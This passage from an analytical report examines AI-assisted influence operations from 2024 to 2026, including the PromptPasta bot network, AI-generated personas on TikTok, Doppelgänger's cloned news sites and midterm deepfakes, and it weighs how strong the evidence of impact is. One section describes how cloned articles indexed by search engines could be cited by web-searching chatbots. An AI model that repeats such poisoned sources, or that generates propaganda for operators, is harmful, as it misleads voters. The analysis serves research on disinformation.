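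The result for sharing was clearer. Participants who had seen copypasta were less willing than the control group to share one of its posts, while AIPasta had no significant effect. When asked what they remembered, some people in the copypasta group wrote only that the messages had been copied and pasted. Paraphrasing may therefore help a campaign mainly because it doesn't discourage sharing the way exact copying does.

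The researchers also found that AIPasta raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats. They had not planned this analysis, and the result only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046), so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The experiment probably exaggerates what a network like PromptPasta could achieve in a single sitting. Its participants were paid to read seven versions of a message on one page, while the accounts Alethea found each posted about one reply a day under other people's posts. Many users who saw one reply would never have seen another. However, the researchers note that repetition tends to work better when it is spread over time, and their participants saw each feed only once.

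### Size, audience and operators

The August report documents the volume of posts but gives no figures for views, likes or replies. Alethea found no link to a specific actor or a foreign government. X had suspended at least 70 of the accounts before the investigation ended.

The September briefing identified at least 75 more accounts, which had replied to news about drug prices around the time of a White House announcement on 31 July. Alethea now thought the network might have more than 1,000 active accounts, with at least 10,000 more waiting to replace any that X suspended. It did not explain how it had reached either figure.

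The briefing presents the new accounts as an attack on pharmaceutical companies, but the main narratives it lists read more like that week's headlines, such as that tariffs could raise drug prices or that drug companies' shares were falling. A bot that echoes the news will mention drug companies when they are in the news. Alethea favoured the more alarming reading in the briefing, which invited corporate communications staff to speak to an expert. In an explainer on the technique, Alethea also told potential customers that false narratives online can lead to boycotts and falling share prices, but it gave no case in which PromptPasta had caused either.

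Antibot4Navalny, a research collective known for tracking Russian bots, later gave a higher count of more than 1,300 accounts, according to Alethea's summary of a Politico article. The collective also suspected that people were overseeing the LLM's output. Human oversight would fit the network's quiet weekends, although a chatbot's refusal still appeared among the replies.

The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* gives more of the collective's figures. About 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a person to type. This is good evidence of automation, but pasted text could appear just as fast. The article reports that the network got 4.7 million views in total and "received" 123,000 replies. If the accounts posted those replies, which seems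 more likely for a network that did little else, each reply got about 38 views on average.

Nearly half of the posts drew a like or a comment, which is better than Doppelgänger managed on X in 2024. The Insider does not say how many of those responses came from real people outside the network, and nobody has published evidence that the replies changed a reader's mind or vote.

It is also unclear who ran the network, although some coverage suggests otherwise. According to Alethea's summary, experts quoted by Politico called the network one of the clearest examples of AI-driven disinformation "emerging from state actors". The Insider reported the researchers' view that the United States had become one of the first G7 countries to use bots domestically outside an election campaign. Both statements go well beyond the published evidence, which shows whom the network supported but not who paid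 for it. The accounts also posted about Ohio politics, including a bill on online gambling. A foreign government would have little reason to care about such issues, so an American client or a commercial firm with several clients seems somewhat more likely, but this is a guess.

### AI in other operations during 2025

The European Union's diplomatic service identified AI in 27% of 540 incidents in 2025. The true share may have been higher, because the figure counts only cases in which analysts recognised AI, and paraphrased text like PromptPasta's is among the hardest to recognise. Matryoshka was also using AI tools by then. Kaplan's "limited" was therefore becoming a poor description of how many operations used AI.

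Graphika, another company that investigates influence operations, concluded in *Cheap Tricks* that AI was helping operators publish more, but that the quality was low. Wack and colleagues had found at DCWeekly that AI-written content need not be low quality, but that site's operators were rewriting finished news stories, which is easier for a model than keeping hundreds of fake Republican personas in agreement about Jeffrey Epstein.

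## 2026: AI-generated personas and images before the US midterms

Alethea's 2024 and 2025 reports mainly covered accounts on X, where the AI-generated content it found was usually a profile picture or a short reply. In 2026, Alethea began describing campaigns whose main attraction was an AI-generated person, such as a fighter pilot or a good-looking Trump supporter talking to the camera.

### Iranian "female pilots" on TikTok

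In late February 2026, during US military operations in Iran, a group of new TikTok accounts started posting videos of women in flight suits and Revolutionary Guard uniforms. The women stood in front of fighter jets and said "Habibi, come to Iran", imitating a popular style of travel video. According to Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, the videos were AI-generated, gained more than 25 million views within days and spread to X, YouTube and Meta's platforms.

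There is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated. Most were created in about the same month and had posted only pilot videos and other pro-regime material. They all used the same caption about Iranians raising their voices for freedom, and several used variations of the name "Fatimah".

Alethea did not estimate how many of the 25 million views came from real people, or say how many accounts it had found. Some accounts gained hundreds of thousands of followers within days, while others had no followers but millions of likes. Near-identical comments such as "Iran strong" filled the comment sections. Alethea took this as a sign of artificial amplification. If bots supplied many of the likes, they may have supplied many of the views too. Alethea still put the view count in its headline and cited it as evidence that AI-generated video can achieve "massive reach".

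Alethea did not name an operator because the accounts contained too little identifying information. It said only that the timing suggested a wider Iranian propaganda effort. Alethea thought the accounts combined pro-regime pictures with protest hashtags such as #WomanLifeFreedom to co-opt the opposition's language or drown it out. It is also possible that someone who only wanted followers copied a viral format and added every popular hashtag about Iran, without caring that the hashtags contradicted the pictures. The other pro-regime material on the accounts makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

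### Pro-Trump influencers

TikTok gave a commercial explanation for another set of AI-generated personas. The New York Times' *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, published in April, describes at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated men and women who praised Trump. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, found nine on YouTube. Alethea's nine were less than 3% of the total, and the company accurately described them as "several additional" accounts.

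Many accounts shared a script. For example, a blonde at a racetrack and a brunette at a stadium both said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." One avatar changed its appearance six times in 37 videos. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers, thought each post probably cost between $1 and $3 to generate, so the 37 videos may have cost $111 or less in total.

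Some posts had more than 500,000 views. Bots may have inflated the engagement, but researchers thought the comments showed that many users believed the avatars were real. Trump reposted content from one avatar, a platinum blonde who spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos and an American accent the next day. His repost was authentic engagement from someone with a very large audience, though the article does not say how many people saw it.

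Nobody outside TikTok could establish who ran the accounts. TikTok reviewed all 304, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved. Unlike outsiders, TikTok can see how and where people log in, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But it published none of its evidence, and it has an interest in finding spam rather than propaganda. Captions like "follow me first if like my live" do sound like spam. The newspaper and its experts found no similar left-leaning network, which could mean that somebody wanted to help Trump or that spammers found his supporters more profitable.

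### Foreign propaganda about data centers

In July, Alethea argued that Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran were amplifying opposition to new data centers in the United States. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), an updated version of the report, acknowledges that the opposition is "real" and that foreign states did not create it.

Little of the evidence concerns AI-generated content. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day. Outlets such as RT and China Daily publish under their own names, so this is open propaganda, not an influence operation in the sense used here. Some of the coverage was in Chinese, for readers in China. Alethea mentioned one AI-generated segment, from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

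The Russian fabrications were covert, but they concerned a data center in Armenia. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation known for invented stories, used a fake version of the technology site TechCrunch to predict that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake would hit the project within 35 days. A second article, on a fake version of Gizmodo, claimed that the data center lacked adequate power and cooling. Alethea did not say that AI had written either article.

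AI was more important in what Alethea called AI slop, content made cheaply and in bulk, often to earn money from clicks. Anonymous administrators in Bangladesh ran Facebook pages with names like "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", which shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. A cluster of TikTok accounts posted near-identical "breaking news" videos with machine narration. Alethea gave no audience figures for the pages or the videos. It claimed in its original report that one such video was unlikely to change anyone's mind, but that a hundred shown in the same zip code could. It offered no evidence that TikTok had ever shown anyone that many, or that doing so would have changed minds.

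### The dispute over Alethea's analysis

Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found no factual errors in Alethea's examples but objected to how it had grouped them. Very little of the material was both false and aimed at Americans. Pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal images that PBS first broadcast, and Chinese outlets had repeated American reporting on electricity prices. Richards argued that grouping such material with fabricated stories made ordinary reporting look suspect and cast doubt on whether opposition to data centers was authentic. People who want to build data centers can use the charge of foreign influence to dismiss their opponents. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data center in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for China, and later admitted he had none.

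Alethea replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". It also said foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realised they don't need to.

The second point is fair. A true claim can still be part of a deceptive campaign, and someone in Oklahoma who reads an apparent neighbour's complaint about electricity bills may want to know that the writer lives in Bangladesh. The first is less convincing. Alethea had warned that this activity, "left unchecked", would lead to stalled permits, radicalised opposition and projects too politically toxic to finish, and had called data centers the first industry where the playbook had "fully played out". These are claims about impact, which Alethea has not measured, so it has little basis for making them.

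Others who looked at the same debate were less alarmed. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, published in June, Dina Sadek of Graphika said the company had not yet seen organised or large-scale campaigns that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions: a network of AI-generated avatars that sometimes mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that might exist only to make money. Graphika had noticed the same kind of page as Alethea, but concluded that Americans were leading the online conversation.

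OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* provides firmer evidence of a covert campaign. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to make comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices, but it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Alethea's updated report describes a fake Maryland news comic that Chinese-operated accounts had made with ChatGPT, but omits this finding about reach. In August, X identified 200,000 accounts while investigating suspected Chinese operations. Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about data centers in a way that X thought might manipulate the debate.

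Walker also cited a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November. This is roughly the kind of disruption Alethea had warned about, but domestic opposition was widespread enough to explain it without foreign propaganda.

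The issue's effect on the congressional races is less clear. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped shape key contests. But a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, found that AI was the deciding issue for only 1% of voters. If the poll is right, foreign posts about data centers could not have changed many votes for Congress.

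### Doppelgänger's return in October

Alethea's last major finding before the vote concerned the Russian operation it had described in 2024. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 50 seed accounts that posed as Israelis or French voters and posted in three waves between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 amplifier accounts then used Invisible Ink, pasting those posts without comment into strangers' conversations. Every amplifier that Alethea sampled from the main pool was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October.

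Alethea estimated that the amplifiers produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. X had suspended many of the accounts, so only about 38,000 of the posts were still visible on 10 October, and outsiders can no longer check the full total. The estimate is plausible because, at the pace Alethea reported of about 80 quote-posts a minute, the network would have reached 150,000 in about 31 hours.

Doppelgänger, which had used fake American personas in 2024 to complain about aid to Ukraine, now used fake Israeli ones to lament that American support for Israel was collapsing and that Democrats had turned against the country. The 9 October wave centred on an AI-generated image of a donkey, the Democratic Party's symbol, tearing an Israeli flag. An illustrator could have drawn the same image. AI probably saved the operators some time and money, but the network's size came from bulk account creation and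 automated posting, which don't require generative AI.

The posts drew little authentic engagement. Kaplan told the New York Times that none had attracted many views or interactions, but that the messages were probably reaching people given the number of posts, according to InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article. A rough calculation supports both points. In 2024, each quote-post seemed to bring the original post between two and four views. At that rate, 150,000 quote-posts would have produced 300,000 to 600,000 views, some of them from bots, spread over dozens of posts about three countries' politics.

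The attribution to Doppelgänger is strong. The network used the operation's known amplification method and its usual chain of redirects, and it cloned three news outlets that Doppelgänger had impersonated before. The operators registered two of the false domains seven seconds apart in May 2025 and the third about 90 minutes later. Alethea acknowledged that commercial vendors sell parts of this toolkit, but the combination would be hard to explain if someone else ran the network. Alethea also cited the US government's attribution of the operation to Russia's Presidential Administration, whereas in 2024 it had pointed to the GRU. American officials told the New York Times that they did not know of this particular campaign, but that intelligence agencies had seen Doppelgänger become more active before the midterms.

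### Could chatbots cite the cloned articles?

In 2024, search engines generally did not index Doppelgänger's clones. By October 2026 Google had indexed some of the fabricated articles, and Alethea warned that chatbots, "especially Grok", might cite them in answers about the election.

A chatbot with web access typically runs a search, reads some of the results and writes a summary with links. One article on the clone of Walla!, an Israeli news site, claimed that 19 Democratic senators had proposed sanctions over settlement construction in the West Bank. Suppose a user asks whether Democrats want to sanction Israel. If the search returns the fake article and the chatbot treats the site as the real Walla!, the user may get an invented story linked to what looks like a reputable source.

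Alethea reported that Google had indexed the articles, which makes it possible for chatbots to cite them. But neither the report's summary nor its web announcement, Alethea's *Operation Doppelgänger*, gives an example of a chatbot doing so, and both describe the problem as a risk. The clones are in Hebrew and French, so they are probably less likely to turn up when an American asks a question in English. Researchers could easily test this by asking several chatbots questions that the fake articles answer, in all three languages, and counting how often the clones appeared among the sources.

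Research on chatbots and the midterms is inconclusive. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests that Ahmed helped to conduct. Chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, summarise an audit in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Those questions have well-known answers, whereas a newly invented story about 19 senators is a harder test because there may be no correction online for the model to find. The potential audience was also fairly small. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information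 about the 2026 election.

### Production and persuasion

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) separates AI's effect on what propagandists can make from its effect on their audiences. AI can increase the quantity and quality of their work, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion is uncertain. DiResta's examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns, a use of AI that no investigator could detect from the finished posts.

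OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published three days later, covers two operations that found audiences in other ways. A Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seemed to be their own research, Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI nonetheless placed the operation in Category Five of the six-level Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

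The Iranian operation made more use of AI in its public-facing work. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. They placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, reaching those outlets' existing readers.

The most visible AI-generated video before the midterms also relied on other accounts' audiences to spread. On 20 October, an account with few followers posted two videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Several research groups attributed them to Storm-1516. Graphika thought AI had probably created the videos, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University said the operation typically uses real actors and swaps their faces with AI. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), 15 bots shared the post immediately,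 and three accounts with large followings picked it up about 12 hours later. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. That is probably more than Doppelgänger got from all its quote-posts, although Alethea did not say how many of the views were genuine.

The distinction was especially important that month because Matryoshka was spreading AI-generated videos in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro appeared to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Some of these videos had viewing patterns unlike those of real audiences. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, they reached 200,000 views in the first hour and then stopped gaining any, with almost no likes or reposts.

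Kaplan compared Russia to "a dark money PAC", an American political group that hides its donors, and told NPR that people should ask whether its messages were "actually effective". She thought the final posts were meant to affect turnout by provoking anger or fear, more than to change views.

### Assessments after the vote

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Talarico won in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) identified him as one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes. The deepfakes did not defeat him, but they may still have lost him some votes.

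Much of the AI-generated material that voters saw came from American campaigns. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought these figures were almost certainly too low. Campaigns can pay to show voters these ads, an advantage over a bot with no followers, but Javaid still concluded that the ads had not swayed people.

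Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts spreading rumours of election fraud, which faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Open Measures saw no disruptive protests or other offline action, and noted that Democrats had done better than the polls predicted. After 2024, Simon and Altay had argued that a large effect from AI would probably leave traces such as an unexplained gap between polls and results. There was a gap in 2026, but it favoured the party that most of the Russian campaigns had attacked.
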